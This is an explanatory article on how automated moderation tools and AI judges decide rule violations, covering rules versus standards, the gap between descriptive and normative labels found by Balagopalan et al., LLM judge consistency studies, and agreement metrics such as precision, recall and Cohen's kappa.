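# Do AI tools judge rule violations as people do, and when should they not decide?

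## What is a tool judging when it says a rule was broken?

Automated rule enforcement is the use of software to decide, or help decide, whether a post, a photograph or a person's conduct breaks a rule. Employers, schools and governments use it, but social media platforms use it most visibly. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes millions of posts and accounts a day, most of them automatically and often before anyone has seen them, according to its *How technology detects violations* (last updated in October 2023).

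Researchers usually assess an AI tool that judges rule violations by comparing its output with people's decisions. This comparison is hard to set up because "deciding whether someone broke a rule" can refer to several tasks, and people who do the same task often disagree.

### Facts, violation and sanction

A restaurant has a sign on the door that reads "No dogs allowed". One evening three customers bring animals. The first has a terrier that barks at the waiters and steals food from the next table. The second is blind and has a guide dog that sleeps under the chair. The third has a parrot that screams through dinner.

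For each customer, the manager has to find the facts (what the animal is, what it is doing and why it is there). The manager then decides whether the customer broke the rule, and finally chooses a response, such as doing nothing, giving a warning or asking the customer to leave. A property that a rule mentions, such as "dog", is a factual feature, while a decision about whether someone broke the rule in a particular case is a normative judgement.

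Nobody would think to separate these steps for the terrier, but they give different answers for the guide dog. It is certainly a dog, so the text of the rule covers it, but if the restaurant made the rule to prevent disturbances, the rule's purpose does not. The parrot is the reverse case, since it causes a disturbance but the text leaves it out. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who uses this same sign as an example, calls a rule over-inclusive where its text covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive where its text misses cases within that purpose (*Rules and the Rule of Law*, 1991).

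A manager who turns the guide dog away may be applying the rule correctly. On Schauer's account, a rule in the strict sense gives a reason to follow its text even when that conflicts with its purpose. If staff may set the text aside whenever the purpose doesn't apply, the sign is only a rule of thumb. Greenawalt (1997), in *The Nature of Rules and the Meaning of Meaning*, points out that the strict reading has a practical advantage, since nobody has to assess each dog's temperament. So two managers can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the rule was broken. Experiments can measure how often people follow the text and how often they follow the purpose.

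Schauer also notes that throwing out the parrot looks like a larger claim of authority by whoever is at the door than letting in the guide dog does. Throwing out the parrot extends the rule to something its author never mentioned, whereas letting in the guide dog narrows it.

In the United States, the law has mostly settled the guide dog's case. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) generally requires businesses with a "no pets" policy to admit service animals, which are dogs individually trained to perform tasks for a person with a disability. The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions about Service Animals and the ADA* covers each step. On the facts, if the dog's role is not obvious, staff may ask only whether the dog is needed because of a disability and what task it can perform. They may not ask for papers. On the violation, the handler must keep the dog under control,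 and a single bark does not count as losing control. On the sanction, staff may have an out-of-control dog removed if the handler does not act effectively, but they must still offer to serve the customer without the dog.

A microphone that counted barks perfectly would therefore do only part of the manager's job. The difference between judging facts and judging violations also matters to developers, because Balagopalan et al. (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that models trained on people's answers about facts give significantly different judgements from models trained on their answers about violations.

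### Rules, standards and unwritten norms

How much is left to decide once the facts are known depends on how the rule is written. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, sets out the usual legal distinction between rules and standards. A rule attaches a fixed result to specified facts. Under a 65 mph speed limit, for example, a driver doing 66 has broken the law regardless of anything else about the journey. A standard, such as a duty to drive "no faster than is reasonable", requires the decision-maker to apply a general principle to the conditions. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when they get their content, which is before people act for a rule and afterwards for a standard.

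"No dogs allowed" is a rule, while "No disruptive animals" would be closer to a standard. It would exclude a disruptive terrier or parrot and allow a guide dog, but people could argue over every animal.

Korobkin treats rules and standards as ends of a spectrum. A speed limit becomes more like a standard if courts keep excusing drivers for reasons nobody could have predicted. A duty to provide "habitable" apartments becomes more like a rule once courts treat every unheated apartment as uninhabitable. Platform policies fall all along this spectrum. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's, a mixture of short definitions, general principles and detailed instructions with exceptions.

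The form of a rule also determines how much power it gives to whoever applies it. Schauer imagines a police officer who may ticket only drivers above 55 mph. She can measure speeds, but she cannot choose the limit or excuse anyone who exceeds it. If her instruction were instead to "ensure safe driving", she would have to work out what safe driving is. A tool applying the speed limit in her place would supply a measurement, but if it applied the "safe driving" standard, its output would take the place of a normative judgement.

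Some norms have no official text. Greenawalt mentions the rule against men wearing hats in church, which people would word differently while agreeing that it exists. Researchers have built tools for both written and unwritten norms. In *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*, He, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024) gave language models ten written household norms, such as not entering an occupied bathroom, and asked which ones the characters in a story had violated. They contrast this with systems like Delphi, which takes a one-sentence description of an act and returns a verdict such as "rude" or "ok" without a stated rule. If two people dispute one of Delphi's verdicts, they have no wording to check, so their evidence about the norm is how other people react.

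### Three kinds of tool

Suppose a diner goes home and writes on a local forum, "The man with the parrot is a pig." The forum bans personal insults.

A keyword filter compares the post with a list of words or patterns. The filters on the chat platform Discord, for instance, combine ready-made lists with words that a community adds, and apply a set response to any match. If "pig" is on the list, the filter stops the post, but it also stops "the roast pig was superb" and lets through "he has the manners of a warthog". The filter detects a factual feature, the presence of a word. Whoever wrote the list had already made the normative judgement. *Automation in Moderation* (Bloch-Wehba, 2021) quotes a description of AutoModerator, the discussion site Reddit's long-standing bot, as a tool for tasks "that require little or no human judgement".

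A classifier is a statistical model that learns from examples. Developers ask people to label thousands of posts as insults or not, then adjust the model until its outputs closely match the labels. Given a new post, the model returns a score. It learns the written rule only through these labels, so a change of rule usually calls for new ones. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this labelling as slow and costly, and older classifiers as prone to miss sarcasm and cultural context. It also cites work in which human labellers reached only moderate agreement on subtly toxic statements.

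The newest kind of tool is a language model that reads the written policy along with the post and judges whether the post breaks it, sometimes giving reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents one such model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* tells customers to supply their own definitions and thresholds, so they can change the rule by editing the written policy.

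Reddit is moving the same way. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), its Rules Hub uses language models to assess whether a post fits the "intent" of a community's rule, whereas AutoModerator usually looks for words and patterns. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) explains that moderators write the rules in plain language and have fewer keyword lists to maintain. Reddit has tested the system in more than 700 communities but does not consider it ready to replace existing tools in the larger or more complicated ones. Assessing intent changes the tool's task from only matching text to also considering a rule's purpose.

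A model's judgments depend heavily on what the developer puts in the prompt. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only Bluesky's short label definitions, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging. The researchers also tried giving the models past decisions instead of the policy, which they compare to common law.

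Platforms can combine all of these tools. Running a large model on every post is slow and expensive, so Kath and colleagues describe systems in which smaller models check most posts and language models handle the unclear cases. TechInformed, citing OpenAI's technical report on the 2025 release, reported that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets could still outperform the newer tool on some complex risks.

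### From score to appeal

Suppose a classifier gives the parrot post a score of 0.82 out of 1. To turn that score into a decision, the platform has to choose a threshold above which it treats a post as a violation. If the threshold is 0.8, the post counts as an insult. Raising it to 0.9 reverses that decision, even though the post and the model are the same.

A platform can also set two thresholds, removing posts above the higher one and sending those in between to a person. Deferral means passing a case to a person because the tool is uncertain or the stakes are high. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to reviewers. Meta then trains the model on the reviewers' decisions. Bluesky divides the work by subject. Software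 assigns six of its main labels, including porn and self-harm, and people assign "rude", "intolerance" and "threat".

The sanction is another separate setting. According to Reddit's description, quoted by Social Media Today, moderators using Rules Hub choose whether a match sends the post to a queue, filters it or removes it. Two forums could therefore run the same model on the same rule and treat the diner differently.

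If the forum removes the post, the diner should learn why. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires a notice giving the restriction, the facts behind it and any use of automated means, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Logora's *Statement of reasons*, a vendor's guide, adds the clause at issue and the routes of redress (an internal complaint, out-of-court settlement and the courts). The facts, clause and restriction correspond closely to the manager's three steps, and the diner can contest any of them. Perhaps the man with the parrot is the diner's brother and the two always talk like this, which the classifier had no way to know.

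Evaluators score a tool against a reference standard, which is a set of human judgements. A false positive is a case where the tool reports a violation but the reference standard has none. A false negative is a case where the tool misses a violation that is in the reference standard. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Meta illustrates the problem with a misleading health headline, a screenshot of it, and a near-identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. An overly aggressive system removes the accurate version, and an overly lax one misses the screenshot.

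Majumdar and colleagues found both errors on Bluesky. They relabelled 1,000 posts that the platform had labelled as harmful and judged 83.7% unsafe, which leaves 163 false positives. They also examined 1,000 unlabelled posts, chosen for their similarity to the labelled ones, and judged 34.6% unsafe, or 346 false negatives. The researchers deliberately picked difficult samples, so these are not error rates for Bluesky as a whole. The counts also depend on the team's own judgments, for which two people labelled each post and a third resolved disagreements.

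### What "reproducing human judgement" can mean

Change the people who supply the reference standard and the errors change with them. There are at least four candidates.

A tool might be meant to decide as one person would, such as the owner of a small forum. Kath and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Yao that gave a language model information about individual readers' psychological traits. The model could then rate the same message safe for one reader and harmful for another. Without that information, it missed the difference.

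More often, the tool's target is the majority opinion. In the study by He and colleagues, three people assessed each household story, and the majority answer was taken as the truth. This method is simple, but it records a two-to-one vote the same way as a unanimous one. For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) instead kept the whole spread of opinion, collecting 625,000 ethical judgements on 32,000 real-life anecdotes. They found that many of the situations divide people.

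Trained experts can also set the standard for correct judgments. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, reports that the company compares its AI systems with its "most experienced reviewers" before deployment. It also reports that AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. AI can make fewer mistakes than human reviewers only if something other than those reviewers' own decisions counts as correct.

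Finally, the target might be the decision people reach after deliberation or appeal, once they have heard each other's reasons or seen new evidence. At Meta, people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

A tool can succeed on one of these and fail on another with the same output. Suppose ten passers-by see a photograph of a dog under a restaurant table, next to the "No dogs allowed" sign. Seven say the owner broke the rule. A tool that returns "violation" matches the majority and contradicts the other three. It also contradicts an experienced manager who knows the ADA and takes the animal for a guide dog. The owner then explains that the dog has no training and only provides comfort. The Department of Justice does not count such a dog as a service animal, so under the ADA the sign applies. The tool's answer now matches the final outcome, but only by luck, because the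 deciding fact was not in the photograph.

A tool can also do well by one standard and badly by another. One that faithfully copies a single reviewer will copy that reviewer's oddities, and so disagree with the majority where the reviewer does. Appeals cover only contested decisions, so a tool can agree with trained reviewers on almost every ordinary post and still do badly on the few that are appealed.

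## Do people judge a violation differently from the facts behind it?

Suppose the restaurant wants software to judge violations instead of the manager. A waiter notes whether each customer has brought a dog, and the software marks a violation if they have. Developers of automated tools can likewise collect people's answers about factual features, which are often cheap to get and easy to reuse, and turn them into verdicts with if-then logic. This reproduces human judgement only if the people who report facts and the people who judge violations would reach the same result.

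Balagopalan et al. tested that assumption and found that people report the features of a violation more readily than the violation itself. According to Zewe, in *Study*, an MIT News article that came out with the paper, the team was collecting data for separate work on how models can justify their predictions when it noticed that the same item got different answers depending on the kind of question.

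### Four invented codes

The researchers wrote four short codes based on real dress codes, school meal policies, pet policies and forum guidelines. An object breaks a code if it has any of three features.

| Code | Features that break it |
|---|---|
| Clothing (office or school) | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meals (school) | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
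| Pets (dogs in an apartment building) | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Comments (online forum) | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender or another sensitive characteristic; threats; obscene language |

The team chose features that a model might plausibly learn to detect, so they avoided any that would require specialist knowledge or guessing at someone's intentions. The dress code, for example, doesn't mention "sexually provocative" clothing. Several of the features are still matters of degree, such as whether a dog is large.

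For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people labelled each item in each of two conditions, which gave 40,000 judgements per code and condition.

In the descriptive condition, the instructions began "We would like you to identify some attributes of", followed by the type of object. People then answered yes or no for each of the three features. They saw no rule and no mention of violations. The researchers counted anyone who said yes to any feature as having found a violation, which gave the descriptive label.

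In the normative condition, people read the code and judged whether the object violated it. Their yes-or-no answer is the normative label. They then marked which of the three features justified their decision.

One person looks at a photograph of a muddy spaniel and says whether the dog is large, badly groomed or aggressive. Another looks at the same photograph and says whether the dog violates a code that bans dogs with any of those traits. Logically, the two should find a violation equally often.

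### How big is the gap?

In all four settings, objects had more violations under the descriptive condition. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The average size of the differences, regardless of direction, was about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets. The two sets of averages are fairly close because most of the differences were in the same direction.

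The researchers also tested whether each object's 20 descriptive labels differed significantly from its 20 normative ones. The share of objects with a significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone can produce a significant difference in up to 5% of objects, so it could account for the result for comments but not the one for meals. The evidence of a gap for comments comes from the average over all 2,000 comments.

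Most people agree about a man in a suit and tie, whichever question they get, so the researchers looked separately at contentious objects, meaning those with at least 20% disagreement among the descriptive labels. Among contentious meals, 63.32% received significantly different labels in the two conditions. Contentious objects were generally more likely to receive different labels, but comments seem to be an exception. Labels differed significantly for 4.91% of uncontentious comments, compared with 3.5% of comments overall.

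The team picked objects in which at least one feature could arguably be present. An ordinary day's posts or school lunches would include more obvious cases, so the average gap would probably be smaller. But people are likely to appeal the borderline cases, and the gap among those can be large even when the average is small.

### Testing the simpler explanations

Descriptive answers still differed significantly from normative ones when people answering the descriptive questions were told the setting, including on as many as half of the contentious objects. Balagopalan et al. added this third condition because knowing the setting could have explained the difference. "High skin exposure" means one thing at an office and another at a nightclub, and only the people in the normative condition, who read the dress code, knew which was relevant. The new condition told people, for instance, that the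 question was whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", or whether dogs "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". This context made no significant difference to the descriptive answers for meals and pets. For comments, it raised the share of objects with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%.

The order of the questions might matter too, because people in the normative condition gave a verdict before their reasons. In a study by Simon and Mahan, jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated the likelihood that the defendant committed the act. But when Balagopalan et al. varied the order, they found no significant difference in how often people reported a violation.

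The word "violation" might also explain the gap, because it sounds like an accusation. The researchers reworded the normative question to ask about compliance and again found no significant difference between the two wordings. This result also counts against a general habit of saying yes, which would produce more judgments of violation under the first wording and more judgments of compliance under the second. But the order and wording checks both used only a subsample of the data, so they could have missed a small effect.

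The features are vague, and people disagreed about them in both conditions, but this subjectivity alone should affect the answers equally in both. If 12 out of 20 people think a dog is large, then about 12 out of 20 should think it breaks a rule against large dogs. In the experiment, consistently fewer people thought the rule was broken.

Random mistakes could also explain the gap. Suppose people are asked about a small, clean, placid dog, and each of the three feature questions has a 5% chance of a mistaken yes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all three answers right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. The other 14% or so of people will record at least one feature, which the if-then logic will count as a violation. People who answer a single question about the violation with the same error rate will be wrong only 5% of the time. The 9-point difference is larger than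 the average gap for clothing or comments, and it requires no difference in how people think.

This arithmetic probably explains some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. The researchers also compared the features one at a time, where slips can't accumulate. For 11 of the 12 features, including whether a dog is large, people judging against a rule (the normative condition) reported the feature less often than people in the descriptive condition did.

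That comparison still has a weakness, because in the normative condition the feature answers served as reasons for a verdict. A person who had just decided that the spaniel could stay had little reason to tick "not well groomed", even if its coat was filthy. Some of the drop in the single features may therefore have come from people being lenient in their verdicts and then choosing feature answers to match.

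### The benefit of the doubt

Balagopalan et al. suggest that people give the object being judged the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly saying that a dog breaks a building's code may harm the dog's owner, whereas wrongly calling the dog large only misdescribes it. People who feel that difference will want to be surer before they report a violation.

A short calculation shows how much surer the labeller must be. Let p be the probability a labeller assigns to the object being a violation. Let F be the loss from a false positive and M the loss from a false negative, and suppose that correct answers carry no loss.

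- Saying "violation" is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
- Saying "no violation" is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × M.

Saying "violation" is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M. Rearranged, this gives the rule:

call it a violation only if p > F / (F + M).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, and the labeller should choose whichever answer seems more likely. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 3/4. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 0.91.

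Suppose 20 labellers see a medium-sized dog, and their confidence that it counts as "large" is spread evenly between 30% and 80%. With a threshold of 50%, 12 of them will call it large. With a threshold of 75%, only 2 will say it breaks the rule, although their views of its size haven't changed. For a Great Dane, all 20 might be 95% sure, and all would answer yes to both questions. The explanation therefore predicts a large gap on borderline objects and almost none on obvious ones. The results for contentious meals fit that prediction well, but the results for comments fit it badly.

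With vague words, it isn't obvious what the probability p refers to, because there may be no fact about whether a 20-kilogram dog is "large". It could be the labeller's confidence that whoever wrote the rule would count the dog as large. Or labellers may have no such probability in mind and just use a stricter sense of "large" when something depends on it. The calculation doesn't show which explanation is right.

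The experiment did not test the explanation directly either; Balagopalan told Zewe that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens". A direct test would vary the consequences of mistakes. The gap should shrink if labellers learned that a violation led only to a friendly reminder. If they learned that the last dog they let through had bitten a child, missing a violation would become the worse mistake, so the threshold would fall below 0.5 and the gap should reverse.

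The codes in the original experiment were invented, so the participants' judgments had no consequences for anyone. A teacher who has to face the student, or a moderator with a quota, might be more or less lenient. The participants were 3,373 workers from the United States and Canada on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Zewe reports that the team wanted to repeat the study with experts such as doctors and lawyers. The researchers also assigned workers to conditions less strictly than they would have in a laboratory. They released the conditions in successive batches and barred anyone who had done one condition from doing another for the same code. They report that the gap remains after controlling for differences in age and gender.

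### What a model learns from each kind of label

Balagopalan et al. tested whether models show the same gap by training two versions of each model, one on descriptive labels and one on normative labels. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the photographs, and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. They then scored both versions' judgments of unseen objects against people's normative labels.

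The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and produced more false positives in all four settings. For comments, the results varied so much between training runs that the loss of accuracy was not significant on every test.

Switching from normative to descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40% label noise to the normative training data, or removing 50 to 95% of the training and validation data. The researchers also tried a larger model, BERT, on the comments. With descriptive labels, BERT was 2.12% more accurate than ALBERT, while switching ALBERT to normative labels improved its accuracy by 5.54%.

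These were small models, and ResNet-50 and BERT were already several years old in 2023, so the exact losses are a poor guide to a system built today. The mechanism is more likely to still apply, because a classifier trained to reproduce its labels will also reproduce their strictness, and a better classifier may do so more faithfully.

Even if the whole gap came from people using a higher threshold, a developer could not correct for it with cheap descriptive labels alone. The size of the gap varied a lot between codes, so the developer would still need some normative labels to know how far to raise the tool's threshold. The researchers recommend at least testing a tool on normative labels from the setting where it will work, and they suggest further training on such labels for a model trained on descriptive ones.

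It is unclear how often real tools have this problem, because companies disclose little about their labelling. Balagopalan et al. strongly suspect that training on factual labels is standard practice. The examples they could identify include a system that checks clothing on construction sites and software that watches students during online tests.

Another objection is that the descriptive labels are the better ones. On this view, if a school bans short skirts and a skirt is short, a lenient judge is wrong and a consistent machine would be an improvement. The experiment can't settle this because it treats the normative answers as correct when it scores the models. The researchers leave open whether people should find the facts first and then apply logic, or reach a verdict and then justify it, but they point out that many institutions do the latter. Juries usually give a verdict without first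 reporting findings of fact, and US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome before one of them writes the reasons. If the aim is to reproduce such verdicts, normative labels are the right target. A school that wants its dress code enforced to the letter may prefer descriptive labels, but it should expect more complaints.

### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

An earlier and influential paper, *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), uses "descriptive" in a different sense. It distinguishes descriptive labelling, which invites people to give their own views, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply one view set out in guidelines. A researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive labelling, while a company that wants its content policy applied consistently needs prescriptive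 labelling.

To illustrate the difference, the researchers had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement within each group with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two judges. A score of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The first group scored 0.20, the second 0.78 and the third 0.15.

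The third group is the informative one, because it shows that the request for an objective judgement achieved nothing by itself. People agreed only when they had detailed guidelines. The posts were deliberately difficult, since an earlier set of labellers had split two to one on every one of them, so these figures exaggerate how much people disagree about ordinary posts. (What a tool should do about such disagreement, among moderators as well as crowd workers, is a separate problem.)

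Balagopalan et al. argue that both paradigms are descriptive, as they use the term, because both ask whether a post has a property, such as being hateful, and not whether someone broke a rule. This seems right for the first group but debatable for the second, whose members were given something very like a content policy. Still, nobody told them that a "yes" meant a violation, and according to the benefit-of-the-doubt explanation, knowing this is what makes people cautious.

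A platform that collects labels therefore has to decide whose standard people should apply and whether to ask them about features or about violations. Detailed guidelines help with the first decision but don't settle the second. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) adds a useful step, in which labellers record the guideline behind each label. Without that record, nobody can later tell which clause a verdict rested on.

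### Do language models show the same gap?

A language model given the policy may need no labels for that rule, so it can avoid the training problem. But its developer still has to choose whether to ask it for a verdict or about features.

Some recent systems ask about the features of a text. *xList-Hate* (2026) asks the model each checklist question in a separate call and never asks whether the text is hate speech. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) also breaks hate speech into component questions and combines the answers with fixed rules. For one dataset, a post counts as hate if the answers for both "targeting" and "abuse" are yes.

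The codes in the human experiment were broken if any listed feature was present, so mistaken yeses accumulated and the result was too harsh. When a rule requires two features, a post with neither is flagged only if the model wrongly says yes to both. With a 5% error rate for each and independent errors, this happens only 0.25% of the time. Missed features are the bigger problem for such a rule, because a model that spots each feature 90% of the time will find both in only 81% of real violations. A checklist can thus be harsher or more lenient than a direct question, depending on whether the rule requires any of its features or all of them.

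*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of whether models judge the parts differently from the whole. The researchers reduced a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, to 57 short rules. Six language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, then judged 500 exchanges between a user and an AI, sometimes seeing one rule at a time and sometimes all 57 together.

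The judges were more lenient when they saw the whole set of rules. Depending on the model, violation rates differed significantly between the two conditions for 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, and the rates were almost always lower with the full set. In one exchange, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI said that it generally was and that it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it saw all the rules.

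The researchers also checked how often a model's overall verdict conflicted with its own rule-by-rule answers. The two conflicted in roughly 10 to 30% of cases with two rules and 40 to 80% with all 57. Some increase is expected, because a yes on any one rule implies a violation overall. If each separate question had a 1% chance of a stray yes, 57 of them would produce at least one about 44% of the time. But as with the 12 features in the human experiment, the shift also appeared in single rules, so accumulated stray answers can't explain all of it.

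The resemblance to the human result is suggestive, but the tasks differ because Liao and colleagues asked about violations in both conditions and never about the facts alone. They also had no human verdicts to compare with, so the leniency might be an error or good sense. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules such as "Be concise and conversational", where a judge that sees only that rule may be too strict.

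Researchers disagree about whether a judge's verdict on one rule should depend on the other rules. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines an ideal judge as one that gives the same verdict on a criterion whatever other criteria accompany it. Lawyers, however, often read a rule in light of the rules around it, and Liao and colleagues cite the legal principle that a text "must be construed as a whole". They object that the models do this without saying so, which means nobody can check it. When they trained one model to match its overall verdicts to its rule-by-rule answers, the share of inconsistent cases fell from 71% to 38%. They add that it would have been equally valid to train the model to match its rule-by-rule answers to its overall verdicts.

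*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) compared models' direct judgements with labels based on features of the text. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as offensive wording and neutral stance, and if-then rules turned the scores into labels. The researchers then asked four other models directly whether each text broke a particular criterion. For offensive wording, the models often flagged mild, joking or quoted language that the feature-based labels treated as safe. For harmful intent, they missed many cases. People in the Balagopalan et al. study were more lenient when asked directly, whereas these models were harsher about offensive wording and more lenient about harmful intent. The comparison is imperfect because a model supplied the feature scores, although the researchers checked a sample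 of the resulting labels against human judgements. In *PROBE* (2026), a language model also over-flagged relative to human annotators, finding violations in 77% of cases compared with their 20%.

Asking a model to go through the features first does not reliably solve this problem. *Judge Anything* (2025) found that checklists generally improved models' scoring, but in one case a checklist meant for harmless pictures of guns led Gemini 1.5 Pro to treat the gun itself as harmful, mistaking a factual feature for the violation. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of fact-checking, models listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. This removed 17 unjustified verdicts for one side or the other, but added 11 unjustified findings that the evidence conflicted. Liao and colleagues likewise found that forcing a verdict on every rule made three of their models more consistent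 and two less so.

The choice may also matter less for some tasks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared models with human raters on essays, chatbot replies and similar material. Their main conclusions were the same whether a model saw one criterion at a time or the whole list. But grading an essay doesn't accuse anyone, so the benefit of the doubt may not apply.

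Which method looks better can depend on who wrote the answer key. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared models that broke an answer into separate claims with models that judged it as a whole. Judging the whole was 7 to 16 points more accurate on a set of questions with several correct parts, where the key required a complete answer. The claim-by-claim method did better on a sample of 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand, more leniently. A developer comparing a checklist with a direct question about violations could have the same problem, since labels built from features may favour the checklist. Testing whether current models, like people, judge a violation differently from the facts behind it would require giving them Balagopalan et al.'s photographs and comments, asking about both the facts and the violation, and comparing each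 set of answers with people's.

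## How is agreement with human judgement measured?

Scoring a tool requires human answers to compare its answers with. The choice of cases, the instructions to labellers and the way of settling disputes all affect the score, even when the tool stays the same.

### Making the answer key

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform builds its reference standard, called the Golden Set. Candidates come from user reports and from samples of what users saw. Specialists' time is expensive, so a statistical model estimates how closely each candidate resembles the posts already in the set, and the least familiar ones get priority. The set therefore covers many kinds of post, including rare and borderline ones, but not in the proportions found on the platform. For example, Pinterest's set for adult content is well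 balanced between violations and non-violations, whereas violations are rare among the posts people see.

Labellers then need detailed guidelines, as the experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed. Pinterest ties each label to a version of its policy, and when the policy changes, specialists relabel the same posts. A tool's score can then drop suddenly because the correct answers have changed.

When labellers disagree, the organisers can take a majority vote or ask another person to decide, as Majumdar and colleagues did for their Bluesky posts. Both methods hide the disagreement, so Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) score models separately on questions that divide people in *Rethinking Ground Truth*.

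Tian and colleagues check whether labellers agree with one another and whether they agree with the specialists. If labellers agree with one another but not with the specialists, they have probably all misunderstood the policy in the same way and need retraining. If they disagree with one another, the policy may be ambiguous or their training may be poor.

### Ten thousand posts

Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts, and the reference standard counts 300 of them as violations. A tool flags 70% of the violations and 2% of the other posts. (The second figure is its false-positive rate, the share of non-violations that it flags.)

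| | Violation | Not a violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags it | 210 | 194 | 404 |
| Tool does not flag it | 90 | 9,506 | 9,596 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Write TP for the 210 correct flags (true positives), FP for the 194 false positives, FN for the 90 false negatives and TN for the 9,506 posts that the tool correctly left alone. The usual measures are:

- Agreement = (TP + TN) / all posts = 9,716 / 10,000 = 97.2%
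- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 210 / 404 = 52%
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 210 / 300 = 70%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.60

F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because this mean stays close to the lower of the two. A tool that flagged every post would have 100% recall and 3% precision. Their ordinary average is about 0.52, but the F1 score is only 0.06.

A tool that never flags anything would agree with people on 9,700 of the 10,000 posts, or 97%, so by raw agreement the working tool is barely better than no tool.

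Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the tool and people would agree if the tool flagged the same number of posts but picked them at random. The tool flags 4.04% of posts and people find violations in 3%, so they would agree on a violation in 0.0404 × 0.03 = 0.12% of posts and on no violation in 0.9596 × 0.97 = 93.08%. Chance agreement is therefore 93.2%. Observed agreement is 97.16%, so kappa is (0.9716 − 0.9320) / (1 − 0.9320) = 0.58. For the tool that never flags, observed and chance agreement are both 97%, so kappa is 0.

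When violations are rare, almost any tool will agree with people about most posts, because most posts are obviously fine. Even a small false-positive rate produces many false positives, because it applies to so many posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one item in 1,000 is a violation and a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

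On a balanced set of 5,000 violations and 5,000 other posts, the same forum tool would make 3,500 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. Precision would rise from 52% to 97%, F1 from 0.60 to 0.81 and kappa from 0.58 to 0.68, but agreement would fall from 97% to 84%. All of these figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common violations were in the test.

If the forum only wants to know how many violations it has, it can correct for the tool's errors. Dobi and colleagues use a standard formula, in which the true share is (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate). Here that gives (0.0404 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) = 3%, which is the true share. But the forum still can't tell from this which of the 404 flags are wrong.

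### Discrimination and readiness to flag

A tool can catch more violations because it has become better at recognising them or because it has started flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, distinguishes these two causes.

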